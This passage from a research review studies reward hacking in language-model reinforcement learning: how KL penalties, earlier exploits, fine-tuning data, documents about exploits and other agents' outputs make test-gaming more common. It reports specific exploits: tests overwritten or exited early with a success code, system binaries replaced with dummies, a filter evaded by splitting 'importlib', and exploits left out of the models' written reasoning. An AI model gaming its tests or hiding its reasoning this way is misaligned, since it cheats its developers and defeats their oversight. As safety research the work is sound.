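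In that case, for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof takes a policy that behaves like the reference most of the time but earns a very large reward $t$ on a fraction $c/t$ of occasions, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, such rewards become rarer under the reference, so making them common requires more KL divergence. But the policy also needs them less often, and this effect is larger, so the total KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

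For example, suppose the reference policy gets a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 or more to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds as much and requires only 0.0003 nats. If the reference policy's rewards were light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, either change would require about 10 nats.

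A policy of this kind produces almost no more true utility than the reference, because it behaves like the reference nearly all the time. The formula for the penalized optimum also fails, because it divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite at every $\beta$. No policy achieves the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, since another policy always achieves a better one.

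The result depends on conditions that often don't hold. For example, it doesn't apply when the reward is bounded, as in pass/fail tests. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true utility of the optimal policy without limit. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. An adversarial search found high-scoring strings, but the reference model was so unlikely to write them that using one in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths.

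Kwa and colleagues doubted, however, that real errors are independent of utility. They think dependence between the two is the likely reason Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. A light tail therefore prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary over-optimization.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training still has to find them. In the example above, the reference policy earns a reward above a million only once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so no run would ever sample one. The danger is greater when a single trick that produces huge scores is not especially rare. A coding agent rewarded for the measured speed of its programs could pose this danger if it sometimes tampers with the clock.

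### Training with and without the penalty

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports a direct comparison. To reproduce an Anthropic experiment, their team at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran (the coding agent's exploit B), or patch the test report to show a pass. The researchers described these exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

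The researchers trained each model with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes at most of these values. In further runs on a model with 32 billion parameters, with values of $\beta$ up to 0.1, lower values led to faster exploitation.

The formula for the penalized optimum predicts the main result. At $\beta=0.02$, an exploit that earns 1 where nothing else earns anything gets most of the probability under the optimal policy if its reference probability is above about $2\times10^{-22}$. A prompt that explains an exploit makes it far more likely than that, even with an instruction not to use it. The experiment shows that a typical small penalty does not prevent exploitation, but it does not test whether a penalty can suppress exploits as rare as B or C, which the models would have had to find without help.

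The penalty did change the reasoning the models wrote before exploiting the tests. In June the same team, writing as UK AISI, repeated the comparison with more runs. Models trained at $\beta=0.02$ still learned to exploit the loopholes, but their written reasoning usually described an honest attempt at the problem before the final code exploited the tests. Without the penalty, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning was more likely to mention the exploit. A second model hid its exploits in about 70% of cases without the penalty and in nearly all cases with it.

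The team attributes this to the penalty applying to every unusual token, including those in the reasoning. If a model can write the exploit without reasoning about it, such reasoning increases the penalty without earning more reward. Penalizing only the final code cut the mismatch roughly in half, which supports this explanation but suggests that it is incomplete. Low divergence in the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model is not exploiting its tests.

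Developers who use a KL penalty commonly keep it this small, and some use none. *ARMOR* notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with $\beta=0.001$ and that DAPO drops the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 also omits it, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on $\beta=0$.

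These recipes still limit how far each update can move from the policy that generated the samples. This makes updates more stable but doesn't limit the total distance over a long run. UK AISI lists Kimi among the developers that use a KL-like term, which may refer to a limit of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues, whom Lambert cites, have shown that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions fairly close to the starting model even without any penalty. Lambert also argues that automatically checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, though this is less reassuring when the checker is a test suite the model can tamper with.

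### Keeping rare behavior in the samples

A KL penalty that limits how far an exploit spreads can also keep it from disappearing. In the earlier example without a penalty, an unsampled exploit fell from 1 in 1,000 rollouts to about 1 in 3,500 as honest solutions rose from 60% to 98%. From the same start, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would use the exploit in about 1 in 600 rollouts, because it preserves the ratio between behaviors that earn the same reward. If the agent then faced tasks too hard to solve honestly, the penalized policy would sample the exploit nearly six times as often as the unpenalized one. The penalty would also preserve rare honest solutions, which would help the agent recover after someone closed a loophole.

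In practice, the penalty may not preserve much diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. The penalty also heavily penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but barely penalizes it for dropping outputs that the reference would produce. Dropping half of the reference's probability and scaling up the rest adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence, and dropping exploit A entirely adds 0.001.

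*ARMOR* measured the consequences in a 7-billion-parameter math model. The researchers trained it until just before its score on competition problems began to fall, made that checkpoint the reference, and continued training with penalties of different strengths. Values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the divergence they penalized, but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large when the policy no longer does things the reference would do. Adding one correct answer from the reference policy to every group worked better, because it guaranteed that the samples included the lost behavior.

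Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy collapse in runs with and without a KL penalty. They proved that any fixed penalty will, in some cases, fail to prevent a policy from concentrating on one strategy. The optimal policy uses the best strategy almost exclusively once the reward gap between it and the second best, divided by $\beta$, passes a threshold. Exploits A, B and C have the same kind of threshold. Strategies that earn exactly the same reward would keep their original probability ratio.

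Even that guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy. Dymetman built a toy model that cannot. It writes three symbols, and the checker accepts a sequence if the first and last match, but the model's choice of the last symbol can depend only on the middle one. The trained model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences at $\beta=0.2$, and on one at $\beta=0.1$. Copying a single symbol throughout was the easiest way to pass reliably, and a small penalty was too weak to prevent this.

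A KL penalty can also keep a policy from trying new behavior. UK AISI cites a finding by Vassoyan and colleagues that a KL term can constrain exploration even when it makes up only 1% of the loss. In UK AISI's own runs at $\beta=0.02$, it made up 2% to 3%. The prompts in those runs described the exploits, so the models did not need the penalty to keep rare behavior available, and a higher $\beta$ had no visible effect on exploitation except to slow it. A penalty that preserves diversity would matter most for an exploit like B, which an ordinary run samples once or not at all, but none of these experiments compared penalties for an exploit that rare.

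## How earlier exploits and training data bring rarer ones within reach

Training rewards only the behavior that a policy samples, but it does so by changing parameters that produce all of the policy's behavior. An update on one exploit can therefore make another more likely, even if the policy has never tried it. Suppose the policy samples rollout $y$ with advantage $A$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any other rollout $y'$ changes by

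$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y')\approx\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The dot product is positive when the parameter changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely. If every behavior had its own logit, rewarding one exploit would affect another only because the probabilities must sum to one. In a real network, two exploits can also share steps. An agent that prints the expected output (exploit A) may first open the test files, which is also a natural first step toward tampering with them.

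The reward for $y'$ does not appear in the formula, so this side effect can spread useless behavior as easily as exploits. But once an exploit appears in the samples, its own reward starts to affect training.

These small gains multiply across the steps of a long exploit. Suppose training on other exploits raised the probability of each of exploit C's four steps from 1/50 to 1/5. Its propensity would rise by a factor of 10,000, from 1 in 6.25 million to 1 in 625, which is higher than exploit A's. A run of 76,800 rollouts would then include it about 123 times on average, instead of 0.012 times. It still might not take over, because its onset would come at around step 700 on the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted. If only two of the four steps became ten times as likely, we would expect exploit C about once in the run.

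### Training on easier exploits first

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) used a curriculum of tasks that ran from simple forms of gaming to serious manipulation of the reward itself, and trained language models on the easier forms first. Success at the early forms made later exploitation more likely, and in some cases models tampered with their reward without any training on tampering. Even occasional tampering matters during training, because reward can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it.

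Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use a quite different one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both behaviors were already fairly common, so these results don't show that learning one exploit can bring a very rare one into the samples.

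An exploit that a model has already learned can stay within reach after a developer stops rewarding it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three loopholes. Around step 180, when about 40% of its attempts were exploits, they copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different grader. Three of the graders each closed two loopholes and left one open. Within 60 steps, the exploit that still worked made up 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on the exploit. The model may have been using all three exploits before the split, so the copies probably switched quickly between known exploits rather than discovering new ones.

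Another copy trained on a correct reward for 80 steps, and its exploitation rate fell to 3%. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, the rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. The remaining 3% may be enough to explain the difference. In the two-behavior model, going from 3% to 25% is about 7.5 times as fast as going from 0.4% to 25%, so the remaining exploits would explain the whole speedup if the original model initially exploited the tests in about 1 in 250 attempts. Whatever the explanation, a developer who fixes the tests in one stage of training should expect exploitation to return quickly if a later stage has the same flaw.

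### Finding exploits without a description

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) gave their models no information about exploits, either in prompts or in earlier training. They trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of adapted and custom-built coding environments with flawed rewards. They used no KL penalty, encouraged exploration with a curriculum, and changed the mix of environments during training because the models mastered some sooner than others.

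Both models found their first exploits fairly easily and went on to find many kinds. They overwrote tests, read the expected outputs and returned them, ended programs early with a success code, and planted fake Python modules for the tests to load. When a task asked for a compression algorithm, one solution saved the uncompressed data in a file, returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and had the decompressor read the file. In one attempt, Kimi took several steps to read the test files. In another, it split the word "importlib" in two to get past a filter against cheating. But Kimi was less likely to exploit at the start, and in one environment, SWE-Fixer, it never found an exploit.

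Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every task. Its tests ran in many different ways and shared only one feature, which was that each was a command that returned exit code zero only if the test succeeded. Both models still found a universal exploit by replacing system programs such as bash or Python with dummies that always return zero. It did not become the dominant exploit, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. A policy that always used it would presumably have passed every task in that environment, so the models had found a proxy-optimal strategy but mostly did other things. One likely reason is that more common exploits, such as overwriting the tests, earned the same reward wherever they worked, so the universal exploit had an advantage only on the remaining tasks.

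It is hard to say how much the earlier exploits helped with the later ones, because the mix of environments was also changing. Tests outside the training environments give a better idea of what carried over. In those tests, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. In one environment, meant to test whether a model would take more processors than it should, GPT-OSS exploited more as training went on. It mostly did this by computing results in advance and reusing them while the timer ran, which the researchers had not expected.

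But the models missed exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious. They often stopped after trying their first idea, even if it was based on a mistake about what the environment rewarded. In a maze task, the models could have searched the file system for the reward function. They rarely did, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. In a number-guessing task, the models took the best-rewarded action when they came across it, but rarely explored enough to find it.

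Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a set of exploits and a tendency to use them, but not a general drive to maximize reward. They also mention more mundane explanations, such as too little training or the slight penalty on long responses, which may have discouraged long searches. If their best guess is right, earlier exploits help most with new ones that reuse familiar steps, and would help much less with an exploit like C if completing it required the agent to keep investigating after a first attempt failed.

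EleutherAI had much less success with reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models. Giving the models feedback and a second attempt didn't solve the problem, and neither did varying the mix of exploit types. In one run, the difference between the rewards from a flawed checker and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that difference came from honest but buggy attempts that the flawed checker accepted.

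The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested on 13 other types. The fine-tuned models included GPT-OSS 20b, which in the earlier comparison had often exploited without being told to look for exploits, and Qwen 3 32b, which had seldom done so but found about as many when told to look. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was an exploit that replaces a function with a mock version, which both models found only after fine-tuning.

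EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's propensity changes slowly and that this is also why reinforcement learning made so little progress. That would help explain why Yudelson and Ivanov succeeded with GPT-OSS, but they also used much larger models and different environments. Two other experiments suggest that the model family matters less than this comparison implies. In one, older Qwen models learned to exploit without help, and in the other, GPT-OSS models failed to learn even with help.

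### Exploits in the fine-tuning examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. If some of those solutions contain cheating, the exploit becomes part of the starting policy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small amount of cheating is enough. The exploits in its training data were accidental, unlike those that Lyu and colleagues planted.

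Their task is based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can write a correct expression, change the numbers or the target to make the problem trivial, or rewrite the test so it always passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original problem.

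OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits, which the filter could not remove because they also passed the test.

Without fine-tuning on these examples, two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on the examples. All of these began reinforcement learning with an exploitation rate near zero, but the rate later peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed near zero in Llama 3.1-8B and below 20% in two smaller models.

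The most convincing evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the researchers removed the roughly 190 exploits from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way. The model almost never exploited, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than in any other version of the experiment. Fine-tuning in general therefore did not cause the exploiting. A policy that copied the exploits as often as they appeared in the original data would have a propensity of 1.2%, twelve times that of exploit A.

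Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits in sets of 2,000 examples. Exploitation started later with 5% exploits than with 10% or 20%, as we would expect if the time to spread depends on the starting propensity. In Llama 3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and exploitation always reached about 80%. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones. Surprisingly, both figures are below the 60% it reached with no fine-tuning. The honest examples may have made it better at the real task, which would leave exploits with less of an advantage.

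The examples may also influence which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, disabled the test in nearly all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without them, always changed the target number instead. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason.

The tendency to exploit carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The researchers showed the models a few of the tests and used an AI monitor to look for solutions that hardcoded the answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Hardcoding was a different technique from those that training had mainly rewarded, which tampered with the test or the problem. However, the share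 would also rise if the models became worse at solving the problems honestly, because it leaves out solutions that fail the visible tests.

### Documents that describe exploits

Even text that only discusses exploits can change how often a model uses them. In the Anthropic study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on one of two sets of invented documents, neither of which contains demonstrations of exploits. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as always exploiting its reward when it can, and the other describes it as never doing so.

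In the largest model of one series, documents of the first kind raised the rate of exploitation from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents of the second kind lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the first kind raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. Another large model showed no increase, which the researchers could not explain. Many of these exploits were mild, such as exaggerating a product's strengths in a review meant to be persuasive.

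A rarer and more serious exploit better indicates how training documents might affect the coding agent. After brief training on answer formats, Haiku tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.02% of cases. Adding training on documents saying that Claude exploits its reward raised this to 0.09%, and Haiku succeeded in 0.03% of all cases. No other version of the model succeeded. In a run of 76,800 rollouts, those rates would mean about 69 attempts instead of 15, and about 23 successes for training to reinforce.

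More realistic further training brought the overwriting back to zero or nearly zero, but the documents may still influence the models after such training. In another experiment, models showed little reasoning about reward after supervised fine-tuning. When they then trained in an environment that rewarded exploits, those that had seen the pro-exploitation documents reasoned about reward much more often. All the models exploited more after this training, whichever documents they had seen.

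*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a later Anthropic study, tested whether a model that learns to exploit coding tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. This required models that exploited the tasks reliably, so MacDiarmid and colleagues either described the exploits in the prompt or trained the model on documents about them before reinforcement learning. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without one of these aids.

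Golechha and colleagues, who ran the experiments discussed earlier with exploits described in the prompt, also reproduced the version with documents. They trained four open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents. The models then mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. But without a hint in the prompt, the trained models hardly ever used the exploits on coding problems, and the original models never did.

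That was enough for both Olmo models to learn to exploit through reinforcement learning without any hints, but the two GPT-OSS models did not learn to. Even for the Olmo models, the researchers had to encourage exploration by using larger groups and allowing each update to raise probabilities further. The models may have responded differently because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training, while the Olmo models had not gone beyond pretraining. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned them.

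In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on about 47,000 documents, then used reinforcement learning for 500 steps on hard programming problems with the same three loopholes. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes despite a small KL penalty. The researchers also trained versions of two of the models with only the documents or only reinforcement learning. Neither was enough on its own, as these versions rarely passed even the flawed tests, although any of the three exploits would have let them.

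All four models were given documents about the same three exploits, but they did not all settle on the same one. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test report. So the documents brought several exploits within reach, and training then selected among them. Llama-3.1-8B also resisted exploitation in *Countdown-Code*, which is another reason not to assume that resistance is a fixed trait of a model.

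The documents in this study described the exploits as misaligned behavior, but the models learned them anyway. In the Anthropic study, documents saying that Claude never exploits its reward made exploitation rarer. Those documents made claims about how the model behaves, while those in the later study explained how particular exploits work. A warning that explains how an exploit works can therefore make it easier to find, even if it also discourages the model from using it. Golechha and colleagues think such documents could easily end up in ordinary pretraining data, and may have already.

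### Exploits in other agents' work

An exploit can also spread through the material an agent reads while it works, without any change to its parameters. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues showed models passing solutions from two other models that had learned to exploit, and presented them as examples from a teammate. The examples came from different problems, so copying an answer would not help.

After seeing ten solutions from the model that altered test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85% of its own solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. No model used an exploit after seeing solutions from the version trained with reinforcement learning but without documents. If a training environment let the agent see earlier solutions in this way, a single discovery could make an exploit common in the samples before any update had reinforced it.

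The researchers also passed solutions along chains of agents, in which each agent saw only the previous one's work. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. But on problems that a model solved honestly at most half the time, several chains kept producing exploits long after agents could no longer see the original source. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the exploits became more common from one agent to the next, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

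## How reasoning about the grader changes the search

In the cases so far, a model reached an exploit by chance, through a similar exploit, or because someone had shown or described it. A model that can reason can also think about how the grader works, guess what would pass, and try that. People have long disputed whether reinforcement learning produces models that think this way, and the dispute began with an argument about exploration.

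### The exploration argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that result, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The robot may later understand that the button drives its training, but it has never earned reward by pressing the button or thinking about it, so its training has given it no reason to seize the button.

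Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with an optimal policy, but Turner argued that their conditions don't hold in real life, where learners never try most of what would reward them. Value iteration, one algorithm with such a guarantee, computes each state's value from the values of the states it leads to, so a huge reward in one state eventually affects choices in states far from it. If people learned this way, they would sooner or later travel across the world for an extremely rewarding drug, even if they had never tried it.

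This applies the earlier sampling argument to the reward mechanism itself. However, Turner's argument concerned a narrow kind of agent. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In a later note, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust actions without learning to predict their consequences.

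The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that incomplete exploration would produce a task-directed agent only if reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice. Where they disagree, a model that understands its situation scores better by choosing actions for their expected reward, so Christiano expected training to favor models that do this.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that it matters where reward and the intended task differ. If they differ only when the model takes control of its own reward, the model may never sample such a case. But if small differences are everywhere, as with human raters, the model can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like. The test suites and AI judges discussed so far have small, widespread errors like these, which any ordinary run will sample.

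Richard Ngo objected that a model can learn other goals long before training converges, so the behavior of an optimal policy may not be what matters. The two-behavior model supports both his objection and the opposing view. If thinking about the grader raises the average reward by only 0.03, the habit spreads slowly, but it may start out much more common than any particular exploit. If it starts in 10% of rollouts, it reaches half of them in about 443 units of time, while exploit A, with an advantage of 1, takes 1,013.

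In a third reply, the commenter jacob_cannell argued that an agent able to predict how training will change it can also predict the reward for something it has never tried, and will try it if the predicted reward is high enough. Turner answered that such an agent would probably care about reward only secondarily. An agent that can predict the effects of training could also avoid sampling behavior it does not want training to reinforce.

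Limiting the argument to model-free algorithms only partly answers this reply, because a policy gradient can train a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarding lever occasionally changes. If the network can see its recent rewards, training favors switching levers after a few failures. After training, the network adapts to a change without further weight updates. Language models also read feedback and task descriptions, and can act on them immediately.

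Turner argues that the many flawed rewards models have exploited since 2022 don't refute the essay, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is finding unintended ways to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. The essay was about the second, while almost everything researchers have observed is the first. Turner cites the curriculum experiment by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which the model modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although its training had led up to that step.

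Turner now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after acquiring other goals.

I think the distinction is sound, but it does less to limit exploitation than it might seem to.

 

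The coding agent can find exploit C without valuing reward at all, as long as it wonders what the tests check.

### Exploits by inference

Suppose the coding agent thinks about how the tests work in a share $r$ of its rollouts. If an exploit appears with probability $h$ in those rollouts and $p_0$ in the others, its propensity is

$$p=r\,h+(1-r)\,p_0.$$

Suppose $r$ is 1 in 100 and an agent thinking about the tests takes each of exploit C's four steps half the time. Then $h$ is 1/16 and the propensity is about 1 in 1,600. A run of 76,800 rollouts would include exploit C about 48 times, instead of 0.012.

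When such a rollout earns reward, GRPO reinforces both the exploit and the thought about the tests that led to it. This raises $r$, which increases the propensity of every other exploit that the same thought can lead to. If rewards for easier exploits raised $r$ from 1% to 10%, exploit C would become ten times as common before it had earned any reward.

Training can reinforce reasoning about the grader even when the model solves the task honestly. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is a behavior, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. A model can seek reward without reward hacking. For example, it might notice that it could hardcode the test answers, suspect that a hidden check would catch this, and solve the task properly. If the solution passes, training reinforces the reasoning about hidden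 checks, which could lead to an exploit in another environment where the model expects no such check.

An exploit can also become common without any visible reasoning about the grader. A simple agent in a boat-racing game can circle for points without any concept of reward. Among the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before an exploit, while Kimi did not.

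### Accidental exploits, then deliberate ones

EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, described earlier, gives some idea of when deliberate exploitation begins. The model was learning to imitate examples, so exploitation might develop differently under reinforcement learning. The researchers searched the model's reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit-related words | Median position of the first such word |
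|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits followed from reasoning that looked innocent. Most later ones looked deliberate, and the model turned to the exploit sooner. But a word search can miss deliberate reasoning that is phrased differently. The problem descriptions also contained hints about the flaws, some written as notes on how the evaluation worked, so a model might have followed a hint in good faith.

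This change explains why the estimates failed. The researchers' method, called importance sampling, drew each opening $y$ from a source $q$ that favored exploit-related reasoning and estimated the exploit rate as the average of

$$E\cdot\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $E$ is 1 if the attempt exploited the tests and 0 otherwise, and $p(y)$ is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself. The method is correct on average if $q$ covers every opening that the model might use. In practice, a limited sample misses exploits that begin in other ways. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. At checkpoint 76, it was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the method was.

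The openings made exploits far more likely. To produce them, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let the copy reason before answering. At the first checkpoint, five words of this reasoning raised the original model's exploitation rate from about 0.03% to 4.1%, and 100 words raised it to 18.6%. But at that checkpoint, the original model would write a typical five-word opening of this kind on its own only about once in 7 million attempts.

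Four types of exploit did not appear in the direct samples until checkpoint 25. They were generally more complicated than the other types. One, for example, installs a hook to read the expected answers while the tests run. For these four, the estimated rate at checkpoint 25 was 8 in 10,000, close to the measured rate of 10 in 10,000. That fits the idea that complicated exploits depend more on deliberate reasoning, although estimates for the other types also became more accurate around then.

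The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. It perfectly separated the exploit types that later passed a 10% rate from those that did not. But most of the cases that stayed below 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart.

### Recognizing a flaw before using it often

Beigi and colleagues tracked a similar change during actual reinforcement learning, in the coding model whose graders they later switched. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two AI judges scored the answers. The model began to assess correctness at around step 27, to predict whether the tests would accept a solution at around step 47, and to explain exploits at around step 103. The share of attempts that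 used exploits rose above 25% at about step 164 and stayed there.

The model could therefore explain exploits about 60 steps before it used them frequently, but not before it first used them. In one example from step 40, the model had already returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and it treated this in its reasoning as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass. When the researchers showed the model a fixed set of exploits, the share it described as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share it recognized as wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

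The model may have stumbled on exploits, earned reward for them, and only then learned what they were. If so, understanding did not produce the first samples, but it could have made the exploits more common and related ones easier to find. The questions also tested whether the model could explain an exploit it was shown, which is easier than inventing one.

Even so, the answers helped predict later exploit rates. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of exploits on which the model showed all three. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of attempts were exploits, those with a high score reached an average of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints with a low score that started at 15% to 30% reached only 25%, so a developer who tracked only the current rate would have misjudged which group would go on to exploit more.

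Reading the model's reasoning would have given less warning, because about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when asked did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing all three lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures also increased, so the change did not simply turn exploits into honest solutions. Still, the drop in exploitation suggests that the model was using what it knew about the tests to exploit them.

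The model retained that knowledge even while training on a correct reward suppressed exploitation, with the score staying at around 0.73. This may also help explain why exploitation returned so quickly under the flawed tests, in addition to the exploits that remained in the samples. The persistence is not very surprising, since training a model to write correct programs does not push it to lose the ability to recognize incorrect ones.

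### Does the model follow its grader?

A model can know what the grader accepts without acting on it. In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A single case like this might have other explanations, such as the model assuming that the user also wanted an even number. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and the developers preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader's preference and $D$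 the developers', the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A model scores 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader, −100 if it always follows the developers, and 0 if it ignores both.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was the user, the developers or an invented EU regulation. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. In two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

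These models changed their behavior after learning what a grader supposedly scored highly, without receiving any reward for the new behavior. If a model can respond the same way to a real flaw in its tests, the flaw can affect what the model samples before training has reinforced any exploit.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. In the model based on GPT-OSS 120b, the gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less. This is consistent with Yudelson and Ivanov's observation that GPT-OSS announced its cheating and Kimi did not.

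The main result still comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training on checkable rewards therefore does not always increase reward-seeking. Differences in the length or variety of training might explain why o3 changed and Olmo did not, but neither experiment tested this.

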